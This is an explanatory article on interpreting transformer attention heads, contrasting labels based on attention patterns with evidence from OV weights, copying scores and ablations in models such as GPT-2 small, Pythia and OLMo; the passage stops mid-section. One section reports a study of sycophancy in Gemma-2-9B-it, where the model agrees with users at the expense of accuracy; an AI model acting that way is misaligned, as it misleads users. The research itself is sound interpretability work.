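# Attention-head labels: telling what a head attends to from what it does, using OV weights and interventions

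## What an attention head computes, and two kinds of label for it

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It carries information from earlier places in a text to later ones. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a human can follow, give individual heads names such as "induction head" or "previous-token head". Many of these names start from a picture of where the head attends, but readers tend to take them as descriptions of what the head does. That inference needs further evidence, for reasons that the arithmetic of a head makes clear.

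### From text to logits

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2). A table called the embedding gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every head and every MLP then adds its output to the stream at each position. (MLPs are the other main components of a transformer layer, and each works on one position at a time.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and a component influences later components only through what it adds to the stream.

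After the last layer, the model uses a matrix $W_U$, called the unembedding, to turn the residual stream at the final position into a prediction. This matrix holds one vector $u_y$ for every token $y$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of $u_y$ with the final residual stream is the logit of $y$, the model's score for $y$ as the next token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

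The residual stream is a sum, so each logit is a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 2 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged.

Just before the unembedding, most transformers apply layer normalization, which rescales the vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector. The split into one term per component is therefore exact only if we hold the rescaling factor fixed at its value on the given prompt. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalization and bias terms out of their equations for simplicity, and the formulas below omit them too.

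### The output of one head

Take a head at position $t$ and write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ when it reaches the head. The head multiplies each $x_j$ by a value matrix $W_V$, takes a weighted average of the results over all positions up to $t$, and multiplies that average by an output matrix $W_O$. In one line, the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at $t$ is

$$h(t) = \sum_{j \le t} a(t,j)\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

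The number $a(t,j)$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $j$. For a given $t$ the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and together they form the head's attention pattern at $t$. The value matrix maps the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small, down to a much smaller space, typically of 64 or 128 dimensions. The output matrix maps the result back up. (Ferrando and colleagues treat vectors as rows rather than columns, so the same product appears there in the reverse order, as $W_V W_O$.)

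The head computes its attention weights using two further matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns $x_t$ into a query vector, and the key matrix $W_K$ turns each $x_j$ into a key vector. The raw score for each pair is the dot product of the query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax over $j$ turns these scores into weights.

The formula has two halves with separate parameters. The QK circuit, which consists of the query and key weights, sets $a(t,j)$ and so determines where the head reads. The OV circuit, the product $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes when it reads a given position. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. In a model without MLPs, the logits in the second run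 are a linear function of the input tokens, and all that remains to study is what each head moves from the positions it reads.

A head's QK and OV circuits have separate weights, but both take their input from the same residual stream. Earlier heads have already altered that stream, so a head's attention pattern can depend heavily on their outputs.

*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the QK half as already legible, since anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, and the OV half as opaque, because the value vectors are dense and their coordinates aren't tied to concepts a human could name. This difference is probably a large part of why people so often name heads after their attention patterns.

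### The effect on one token

Because logits are dot products with the residual stream, the head's own contribution to the logit of a token $y$ at position $t$ follows directly:

$$\text{direct effect on } y = \sum_{j \le t} a(t,j)\; u_y \cdot W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $u_y$ is again the unembedding vector of $y$. Each term in the sum multiplies an attention weight, which is never negative, by the number $u_y \cdot W_O W_V x_j$, which can have either sign. The sign of this second number determines whether reading position $j$ raises or lowers the logit of $y$.

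For example, suppose a head at the end of a sentence puts 0.6 of its attention on the name "Mary", and the second number at that position is +5 for $y$ = "Mary". Reading "Mary" then adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the logit of "Mary". If the sign of every entry in $W_O$ were reversed, reading "Mary" would subtract 3 instead, but the attention pattern would stay the same on every prompt where the head's input is the same. If the second number were zero, the head would attend to "Mary" just as strongly but leave the logit of "Mary" unchanged.

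A head's direct effect can be small even though the model relies on it, because the formula covers only the direct path from the head's output to the unembedding, and later heads and MLPs also use that output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one behaviour in GPT-2 small back from the logits and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 contributed indirectly by changing where the later heads attended.

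### Two tasks

Much of the evidence about head labels comes from two simple tasks, each with a known right answer.

The first is indirect object identification. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, where each name is a single token. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

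The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, however, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference ignores those other words, as well as anything that raises or lowers both names' logits by the same amount. It is therefore a good measure of the choice between Mary and John, but not of whether the model is about to produce a name at all. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to audit GPT-2 small, partly because the model gets some prompts right and others wrong,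 and because earlier work on the heads involved is available for comparison.

The second task is continuing repeated sequences. If a token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, the model should predict B, which researchers write as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it should predict "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this on repeated sequences of random tokens. In ordinary text, a model could often guess B from its knowledge of which words go together, but with random tokens only the earlier occurrence can help.

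In the small models that the same group had reverse-engineered, two heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of B holds information about A. The later head, called the induction head, uses that information to attend from the second A to B, and raises the logit of B.

Copying from the context helps in both tasks, but it is enough only on the repeated sequence, where a head can solve the task by finding B and raising its logit. In the sentence about Mary and John, a head that raised the logit of every name it found would favour John at least as much as Mary, since John occurs twice. Some part of the model has to lower John's logit or keep the copying heads from attending to John.

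### Pattern labels and mechanism labels

A pattern label names a head based only on where it attends. A mechanism label is a broader claim about what the head reads, what it writes, and how this affects the model's output.

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, written L10H7 with both numbers counted from zero, can be given either kind of label. At the end of the sentence about Mary and John, it attends back to "Mary", so "a head that attends to the indirect object" is an accurate pattern label. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the same head a mechanism label. According to the paper, when earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, L10H7 attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. Here it lowers the logit of "Mary", the correct answer. Wang and colleagues had already found other heads in the same model, the name movers,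 that also attend to "Mary" but raise its logit. The mechanism label therefore distinguishes L10H7 from the name movers, while the pattern label fits them all.

"Induction head" is the main example of a term that can serve as either kind of label, depending on who uses it. Olsson and colleagues require an induction head both to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching, which depends on the QK circuit) and to raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying, which depends on the OV circuit). A head can score much higher on one than the other. In a 40-layer model, a head that copies text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying, while a head that helps with translation scored 0.85 and 0.20.

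Other researchers keep the name and drop the second requirement. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) sorts heads into six classes, including induction, previous-token and first-token heads, solely by whether their attention to the relevant positions is at least 30 times a uniform baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) departs further from the original meaning. In its tables of head roles, the induction label applies to heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. The paper measures copying through the OV matrix separately, but a reader who knows only the name would not guess which definition applies.

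Pattern labels are often sound descriptions. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), "readers" are heads with 0.29 to 0.44 of their attention on the labels of the worked examples in a prompt, and "query heads" have 0.34 to 0.74 on the sentence to be classified. An intervention had already identified these heads as important, and the names classify them by what they attend to. A label based on an attention pattern is more likely to mislead when it names a function. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses "answer decision head" for a head whose attention concentrates on the chosen answer and falls away from the other candidates. A causal test had identified this head as important too, but its attention pattern would look the same if the decision had been made earlier and the head only passed it on, or if the head lowered the score of the answer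 it attends to.

A head's attention pattern and its function can also develop at different times during training. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compares saved versions of two open models. At an early stage of OLMo 1B, a group of heads that would later attend to the first token barely did so yet, but removing the group still cut accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations relative to matched control heads. At an early stage of Pythia, heads already attended to the previous token, but the model did not yet depend on them. Two checkpoints are too few to tell how often this happens, but they are enough to show that the pattern is not simply a weaker measurement of the function.

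### Promoters and suppressors

The simplest mechanism labels add to the pattern only the sign of the head's effect on a logit. A promoter raises the logit of the token it attends to, or of another stated token, and a suppressor lowers it. Terms for suppressors vary. McDougall and colleagues call heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens "negative heads", and *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) contrasts "writers" with "cancellers".

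Both words are incomplete without a named token. L10H7 suppresses "Mary" in the sentence above, which makes "John" more likely. Suppression doesn't always harm the prediction. In McDougall and colleagues' example, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". Lowering the logit of "love" leaves more probability for "war", the right continuation. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer, two-head model in which, judging by the weights, one head copies names forward and the other helps produce the right answer by suppressing the wrong name.

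A head's label can also depend on the measure used. If a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 2 and the logit of "John" by 3, it suppresses both names but raises the logit difference by 1, making the model more likely to choose Mary over John. When the task is to answer Mary, "suppressor" and "positive contribution to the task" are both accurate labels for this head, but each is incomplete on its own.

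To support a label, researchers usually look first at the head's attention patterns, then at its OV weights and what it writes on prompts. Stronger tests intervene in the model by removing the head or swapping activations between prompts. Tests on other tasks show whether the head's effect keeps the same sign.

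## Evidence from attention patterns

A model with hundreds of heads produces too many attention heatmaps to examine by hand, so researchers usually reduce each head's patterns to one score and inspect only the heads that score high.

### Three standard scores

Most pattern scores use a repeated sequence of random tokens so the experimenter knows which earlier position is relevant to each token. Wang and colleagues drew 100 random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, repeated them once to make a 200-token sequence, and ran GPT-2 small on many such sequences. They averaged three sets of attention weights for each head. The second column below describes the weights for a token at position $i$, and the third applies them to the last word of "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

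| Score | Attention weight averaged | Target in the example | Heads with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | from $i$ to $i-1$ | the second "The" | L2H2, L4H11 |
| Duplicate-token | from $i$ in the second copy to the same token in the first copy, $i-100$ | the first "cat" | L0H1, L3H0 |
| Prefix-matching (also "induction score") | from $i$ in the second copy to the token after that earlier occurrence, $i-99$ | "sat" | L5H5, L6H9 |

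All three scores run from 0 to 1. A prefix-matching score of 0.8 means that the head puts 80% of its attention, on average, on the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The duplicate-token target is that previous occurrence itself. It is only one position before the prefix-matching target, but the two positions hold different information.

A score describes a head only on the kind of text used to measure it, so a low score on random tokens doesn't show that the head lacks the pattern on other text. L0H10 doesn't stand out for duplicate-token attention on random tokens. In the sentences about Mary and John, however, it attends from the second "John" to the first, although it also puts some attention on the words between. Wang and colleagues found that on ordinary web text it mostly attends to the current token, but attends to an earlier copy if the current token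 is a repeated name.

Attention also picks out a position rather than a word, and by the middle layers, the residual stream at a position contains whatever earlier heads have moved there. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, four heads in layers 7 and 8 redirect later heads. These four attend from the end of the sentence mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Part of the information they pass on is the position of the first "John". They don't attend to the first "John" directly, but earlier heads have already copied its position to the second. Someone who saw only the heatmap would probably guess that the four heads were moving the name.

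### Why no pattern score has a sign

Attention weights are never negative, so, as the formula for the direct effect showed, only the OV circuit can give that effect a sign. Suppose two heads both put 0.8 of their attention on "Mary" at the end of the sentence, and the remaining 0.2 falls on positions that don't affect Mary's logit. Reading "Mary" adds 5 to her logit per unit of attention in the first head, and subtracts 5 in the second:

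- First head: 0.8 × (+5) = +4
- Second head: 0.8 × (−5) = −4

The two heatmaps are identical. If the rest of the model left Mary and John tied, and neither head affected John's logit, the first head alone would make Mary about 55 times as likely as John, and the second alone would make John more likely by the same factor. With both heads present, their contributions cancel, so the heatmaps show two heads concentrating on the right answer even though they have no combined effect on it.

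A more elaborate score computed from the attention pattern can't distinguish the two heads. The largest weight in the pattern, its entropy (how widely the attention is spread) and the average distance it covers are all functions of the attention weights, so they are the same for both heads. More prompts don't help either, as long as the two patterns keep agreeing. Comparisons between prompts can give negative numbers, since a head may attend less to "Mary" in one sentence than in another, but the sign doesn't show the direction of the head's effect. If the weight on "Mary" drops by 0.3, the logit for "Mary" falls by 1.5 in the first head and rises by 1.5 in the second.

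Attention weights are also a poor guide to how much different heads contribute relative to each other. A third head that put only 0.2 of its attention on "Mary" but added 30 per unit of attention would contribute +6, more than the first head contributes with four times the attention.

### Name movers and negative name movers

The name movers and L10H7 in GPT-2 small are real heads much like the first two in this example. Wang and colleagues identified three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, whose attention to "Mary" averages 0.59 over the study's sentences. They classified L10H7 and another late head, L11H10, as negative name movers.

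An intervention first separated the name movers from L10H7 and L11H10. It replaced a head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with different names. Replacing a name mover's contribution lowered the logit difference between Mary and John, while replacing that of L10H7 or L11H10 raised it.

For each name, Wang and colleagues plotted the head's direct effect on the name's logit, measured as a dot product, against its attention probability on the name, summed over both occurrences for "John". For the name movers, the correlation over 500 samples was above 0.81, so the more such a head attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit. They describe the negative name movers as sharing all the properties of name movers, except that they write in the opposite direction to the names they attend to. A separate test on the OV weights also distinguished the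 two types of head.

The dot products leave out the layer normalization before the unembedding, so they aren't in exact logit units. Wang and colleagues tried several ways to approximate that step and got similar plots and correlations.

Because the correlation is high, once a researcher knows that L9H9 promotes the names it attends to, its attention weight is a good estimate of how strongly it does so in a given sentence. Only the vertical axis, which uses the head's output, shows whether the head promotes or suppresses those names.

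Wang and colleagues appear to describe another head in two conflicting ways. When they removed the name movers, eight other heads took over part of the work. Two of these, L10H2 and L11H9, attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and raise both names. The appendix describes L9H7 as attending to the second "John" and writing negatively, while the main text describes what appears to be the same head as copying the second "John". Both descriptions fit the head's attention pattern, but they give it opposite effects.

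### Induction heads and anti-induction heads

Olsson and colleagues guarded against this problem by defining induction heads as heads that do both prefix matching and copying. They noted that some heads score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, and called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads, which their definition excludes. They are commonly called anti-induction heads, and the later discussion of L10H7 covers why a model might have them.

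The negative name movers behave similarly on sequences of repeated random tokens, where they lower the logit of the correct next token. Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to that logit. L5H5 and L6H9, which they classed as induction heads, were among the 20 largest contributors, and most of the name movers also contributed positively.

Even among heads that promote tokens, a higher prefix-matching score doesn't mean more copying. Olsson and colleagues scored a literal-copying head, a translation head and a head that matches abstract patterns. The abstract-pattern head had the highest prefix-matching score, 0.94, but its copying score of 0.69 was below the literal-copying head's. They chose these heads as illustrations, so the scores can't establish a general correlation. Attention can also affect the output indirectly. The translation head often attends to the matching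 word in the other language without directly raising the logit of the translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

In practice, researchers often measure prefix matching and leave out copying. Olsson and colleagues themselves used only a prefix-matching score when they tracked how induction heads form during training. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) argue that prefix matching alone is the better criterion. They cite pruning experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2023), in which a model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly as the researchers removed heads in order of copying score. Doan and colleagues reason that if nearly every head copies to some extent, copying does little to distinguish induction heads from the rest.

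This is a reasonable argument about detection, since a property that most heads share won't single out a few of them. But it doesn't show that a head with high prefix matching copies. A head with a strongly negative copying score would pass the test just as easily, and calling it an "induction" head would then suggest the wrong sign for its effect.

To compute the score, Doan and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens, leaving out the most and least frequent 4% of the vocabulary, and repeated the sequence four times. They averaged each head's attention to the relevant earlier positions over five such draws and ranked the 1,024 heads of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Their paper describes the relevant position in two ways. In one, the head attends to the token that matches the next one to be generated (prefix matching). In the other, each token attends to its own most recent earlier occurrence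 (the duplicate-token score). These definitions would select different heads, and it is unclear from the text alone which one the code uses.

Doan and colleagues found that the top heads affected the model's performance, whichever score they used to rank them. They gave the model 10 worked examples of a classification task, such as telling patterned strings like "XHXH" from random ones, and then disabled the highest-scoring heads. Disabling one head changed little. Disabling three or more reduced recall on the patterned inputs by about 76% on the tasks with letters and by 53% to 63% on the two tasks with words. Disabling more heads also led to broken outputs, so some of the later damage is probably not specific to finding patterns. The experiment suggests that the heads are important as a group for these tasks, but it doesn't show whether each head promotes the token it attends to.

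A head can even meet both parts of Olsson and colleagues' definition on one prompt and do something else on another. L5H5 and L6H9 meet both parts on repeated random tokens. In the sentence about Mary and John, they attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Plain induction would predict "went" again, but Wang and colleagues found that later heads use the output of these two heads as a signal of where the first "John" stood.

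### Does the model depend on heads with a clear pattern?

The sign of a head's effect is one gap in the evidence from attention, and the model's dependence on the head is another. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* examines this second gap in three open models of about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. Its test, which it calls closure, has four steps:

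1. Run the model on a batch of prompts and record its loss, its accuracy and the logit of the correct next token. (Loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct token, so higher is worse.)
2. Set the outputs of a chosen group of heads to zero, run the same prompts again and record the changes.
3. Repeat this with five random groups of the same size, drawn from the remaining heads.
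4. Subtract the average change in the random groups from the change in the chosen group, and divide by the standard deviation of the five random changes. The result is a number of standard deviations, written σ.

To pass, a group must raise the loss and lower both accuracy and the correct token's logit when removed. Removing it must also do clearly more damage than removing the random groups on at least one measure, by roughly 1.8σ or more. At most one of the five random groups may raise the loss as much when removed.

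The paper first applies the test to groups found from attention alone. For each prompt, it marks a head as focused if the head's largest attention weight, on any token, is above that head's own median. It then clusters heads that tend to be focused on the same prompts. All four groups found in Pythia and OLMo passed, one only weakly. The clearest result came from a group of 10 early heads in OLMo, tested on natural text. Removing them cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while each of the five random removals slightly improved the loss.

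The result was different in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. Clustering on natural text found almost no structure until the paper separated the prompts by which MLPs they used. One set of 637 prompts then showed structure 3.05σ stronger than in random splits of the prompts, which led to a group of 22 heads. Removing the group *reduced* the loss by 0.65 on those prompts and by 1.25 on the others, compared with 0.08 and 0.20 for the random groups. Attention statistics had picked out an unusual set of heads, but removing them had the opposite net effect on the loss from what the paper expected for a working circuit.

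The failure is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On the 637 prompts, removing the heads also lowered the correct token's logit by 1.52. The paper counts this as an effect in the wrong direction, although a falling logit is damage under its own criteria. The conclusion about those prompts therefore depends mostly on the loss. On the other prompts, all three measures improved.

### Patterns and dependence during training

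The paper runs the same test on versions of the three models saved at different points in training, including the two early cases from the previous section. It selects heads that have a recognisable pattern at the end of training, such as attending to the previous token or to the first token of the text, and removes those heads from earlier versions. A head counts as having the pattern if its selectivity is at least 30, where selectivity is the head's average attention to its target position divided by a baseline for other positions.

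A positive loss effect or a negative accuracy effect in the table means that removing the heads did more damage than removing random ones.

| Model and training step | Heads, by final pattern | Selectivity | Loss effect | Accuracy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, step 512 | previous token | 74 | −5.4σ | +1.4σ |
| Pythia 1B, step 1,000 | first token | 3.1 | +2.6σ | −1.9σ |
| OLMo 1B, step 1,000 | first token | 0.6 | +0.4σ | −6.1σ |
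| OLMoE, step 5,000 | first token | 4.6 | +2.4σ | −8.4σ |
| OLMoE, step 100,000 | first token | 29.6 | −0.1σ | −6.1σ |
| OLMoE, step 200,000 | first token | 187 | −0.1σ | −5.8σ |

At step 512, after about a billion tokens of training, Pythia already had clear previous-token heads but didn't yet depend on them. A previous-token head may be useful only when a later head, such as an induction head, uses its output, and those later heads may not have formed yet. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and it leaves the cause open because its results can't separate the effect of the amount of training from the effects of head type and model.

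In OLMo at step 1,000, the heads that later became first-token heads had a selectivity of 0.6, meaning they attended less to the first token than to the baseline positions, yet removing them lowered accuracy. In OLMoE, selectivity rose about sixfold between steps 100,000 and 200,000, while the effect of removing the heads on accuracy hardly changed.

It is tempting to read the OLMo case as a function that exists before its pattern does, and the paper reads it this way. Three things weaken that reading:

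- **The loss barely changed.** On loss, the group was only 0.4σ worse than the random groups, so the case depends on accuracy. The paper considers accuracy the more reliable measure here.
- **There were only five random groups.** Five values give a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the control effects are approximately normal, a gap of 6.1σ estimated this way would arise by chance very roughly once in 200 comparisons, and not once in a billion as "6.1σ" might suggest.
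- **The final pattern determined which heads to test.** The result shows that heads which later attend to the first token already mattered at step 1,000. They may have been doing something different at that stage.

In the early results for Pythia and OLMoE, first-token heads also mattered while their selectivity was still low, which makes it less likely that the OLMo result is a fluke. There is less evidence of heads with high selectivity that matter little, because the paper's results table includes previous-token heads at only one checkpoint.

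### A head that attention measures missed

Similar mismatches appear in a fully trained model. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied the tendency of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. They gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a neutral persona and with three personas that agree out of warmth, a wish for approval and fear of conflict, respectively. They compared 96 heads across six layers using six measures.

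Five of the six measures describe attention: its entropy, its span, the fraction on the persona description, the fraction on the situation, and how it shifts between parts of the prompt. The sixth is the size of the head's output, which also depends on the OV circuit. L30H7 did not stand out on any of them. Jain and colleagues found it only by removing heads, and they call it the most sycophancy-specific head in their data, with a specificity of 13 to 23.

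That specificity figure is hard to interpret. To calculate it, Jain and colleagues divide the change in the model's predictions when they set a head's output to zero by the change when they replace the output with its average. The ratio is high when using the average changes little, which suggests that the average is a fairly good substitute for the head's output, but they take a high ratio to mean that the average can't substitute for the head. In a second comparison, which avoids this problem, setting L30H7 to zero changed the predictions 2.34 times as much under the warm persona as it did on average under the other two. The head's effect therefore seems to depend on the persona, though "most sycophancy-specific" is a stronger claim than the ratio supports.

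L26H12's attention shifted more than any other head's when the persona changed, but removing the head barely affected the output. Jain and colleagues conclude that the shift results from the model's state and does not cause its behaviour. Their results leave some doubt, because several of the heads they studied compensate for one another, so removing one can understate its role. Some heads stood out in both attention and ablation, including L22H10, which moved an extra 22 to 23 percentage points of its attention onto the persona description under all three sycophantic personas.

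These removal experiments also don't show whether L30H7 promotes or suppresses agreement. Jain and colleagues measured changes in the predictions with KL divergence, a distance between two probability distributions that is never negative. A large value means that the predictions changed, but it would be just as large for either kind of head.

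## Evidence from the weights: the sign and content of the OV matrix

The OV weights can show whether a head promotes or suppresses a token, which an attention pattern cannot. They also give some idea of which tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given word. Because the weights are the same for every prompt, researchers can examine them without running the model.

### One matrix from tokens to logits

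Elhage and colleagues multiply a head's OV circuit by the embedding matrix $W_E$ on one side and the unembedding on the other. The result is a matrix that goes straight from tokens to logits:

$$M = W_U\, W_O\, W_V\, W_E$$

The factors act from right to left. For the token "Mary" in GPT-2 small, the steps are:

1. $W_E$ turns "Mary" into its embedding, a vector of 768 numbers.
2. $W_V$ maps the embedding down to a value vector of 64 numbers.
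3. $W_O$ maps the value vector back up to 768 numbers. This is what the head would add to the residual stream if all its attention were on "Mary" and the stream there still held only the embedding.
4. $W_U$ takes the dot product of that vector with the unembedding vector of every token, which gives about 50,000 changes in logits.

Those 50,000 numbers are the column of $M$ for "Mary". In general, the entry in row $y$ and column $s$ is $u_y \cdot W_O W_V e_s$, where $e_s$ is the embedding of $s$. This is how much the head adds to the logit of $y$ per unit of attention to $s$.

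Each diagonal entry of $M$ is a token's effect on its own logit. These entries should be mostly positive for a head that copies what it reads and mostly negative for a head that suppresses it.

However, some copying appears in entries off the diagonal. Tokenizers often have a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that, when the current token is "R", attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". These heads copy the word through the entry in the column for " Ralph" and the row for "alph".

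With 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read. Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries in small one-layer models and found that most heads used much of their capacity for copying. To compare heads across a whole model, researchers need to reduce each matrix to a few numbers, but they first have to determine which of its signs are meaningful.

### Which signs mean something

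The sign of $W_O$ alone means nothing. If we reverse the sign of every entry in both $W_O$ and $W_V$, the two changes cancel:

$$(-W_O)(-W_V) = W_O W_V$$

Reversing the signs of both $W_V$ and $W_O$ leaves the head's output unchanged on every prompt, provided we also reverse the value bias if there is one. Reversing $W_O$ alone turns a promoter into a suppressor, but we can't tell which of the two a trained $W_O$ belongs to without also looking at $W_V$. More generally, for any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$ and $W_V$ with $R W_V$ leaves the product unchanged, so the individual coordinates of a value vector have no fixed meaning.

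In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) ran GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is" and converted each head's weighted average of value vectors into a ranking of tokens. Without $W_O$, the top 50 tokens showed no relation to the top 50 for the whole attention layer's output. When they multiplied by $W_O$ first, the two lists overlapped, and the overlap grew with depth before dropping somewhat in the final layers.

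The sign of an entry in $M$ can also mislead, because softmax ignores any constant added to all logits. Suppose reading "Mary" adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" but 5 to the logit of every other token. The entry for "Mary" is positive, yet the head makes "Mary" less likely. The usual remedy is to subtract the mean of each column, which changes this entry to about −2. The TransformerLens library can do this by centring $W_U$. Its *HookedTransformer* documentation explains that components which add the same amount to every logit would otherwise mislead the user. This step is unnecessary for logit differences.

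Centring compares a token with the average of the whole vocabulary, where a rare fragment of computer code counts as much as "the". On a real prompt, the relevant average gives more weight to likely tokens. For a small amount of attention $a$ on token $s$, the change in the log-probability of $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log p_y \approx a \left( M_{ys} - \sum_z p_z M_{zs} \right)$$

where $p_z$ is the probability that the model would give to token $z$ without the head. If a head raises "Mary" by 2 relative to the vocabulary but raises the most likely continuation by 4, "Mary" may still become less probable. The centred sign is therefore a sensible default when there is no particular prompt in view, but it can't settle what happens to a probability on a given prompt.

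### The eigenvalue copying score

Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues of $M$ to summarise copying in one number. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. For the full OV matrix, an eigenvector is a weighted combination of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, reading that combination raises the logits of the same combination. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, which often divide tokens into two opposed groups, such as singular and plural words. With a positive eigenvalue, each word then raises the logits of its own group and lowers those of the other. With a negative eigenvalue, each word lowers the logits of its own group.

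The copying score adds up the eigenvalues and divides by the sum of their absolute values:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score runs from −1 to +1. Some eigenvalues are complex, but these come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so it scores near zero. In one of their one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues judged from the eigenvalues that 10 of the 12 heads were significantly copying, which agreed with their reading of the individual entries.

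The score takes little compute, even though $M$ is large. Everything in the head passes through a value vector of 64 numbers, so $M$ has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues. These are also the non-zero eigenvalues of the 64-by-64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which has the same factors in a different order.

The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries. The copying score therefore has the same sign as the average effect of a token on its own logit, and the eigenvalues add nothing to the diagonal as far as that sign is concerned. An average can also hide exceptions. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of some tokens when it reads them. A small example has just two tokens:

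| | Reading "hot" | Reading "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on "hot" | +4 | +2 |
| Effect on "cold" | −3 | −1 |

The eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so the copying score is +1, the highest possible. But when the head attends to "cold", it lowers the logit for "cold" and raises the logit for "hot". Elhage and colleagues still regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, because such eigenvalues rarely arise by chance and agreed with manual inspection in the models they studied.

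Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that mostly attend to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_O W_V$. They suggest that these heads may delete information from the residual stream to make room for other uses. Such a head could look like a suppressor even if it mainly cleared away information that later layers no longer need and had little direct effect on the next-token prediction.

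### A sign without content

Even when the copying score gets the sign right, it leaves out what the head promotes. Take a vocabulary of four words: hot, cold, big and small. One possible OV matrix is minus the identity, where reading a word lowers that word by 1 and does nothing else. Another lowers each word by 1 and raises its opposite by 1:

$$
M_{\text{suppress}} =
\begin{pmatrix}
-1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\
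0 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\
0 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\
0 & 0 & 0 & -1
\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
M_{\text{antonym}} =
\begin{pmatrix}
-1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\
1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\
0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \\
0 & 0 & 1 & -1
\end{pmatrix}
$$

The four eigenvalues of $M_{\text{suppress}}$ are all −1, and those of $M_{\text{antonym}}$ are −2, −2, 0 and 0. Each set sums to −4 and its absolute values sum to 4, so both matrices have a copying score of −1. Their diagonals are also identical.

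The two heads would change the model's predictions in quite different ways. Suppose all four words start with a probability of 25% and the head puts its full attention on "hot". With $M_{\text{suppress}}$, "hot" falls to 11% and each of the other words rises to 30%. With $M_{\text{antonym}}$, "hot" falls to 7% and "cold" rises to 53%, while "big" and "small" fall to 20% each. Only $M_{\text{antonym}}$ specifically promotes the opposite, since $M_{\text{suppress}}$ raises all the other words in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

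Small changes to the antonym matrix also show that there is no one copying score for "a head that promotes opposites":

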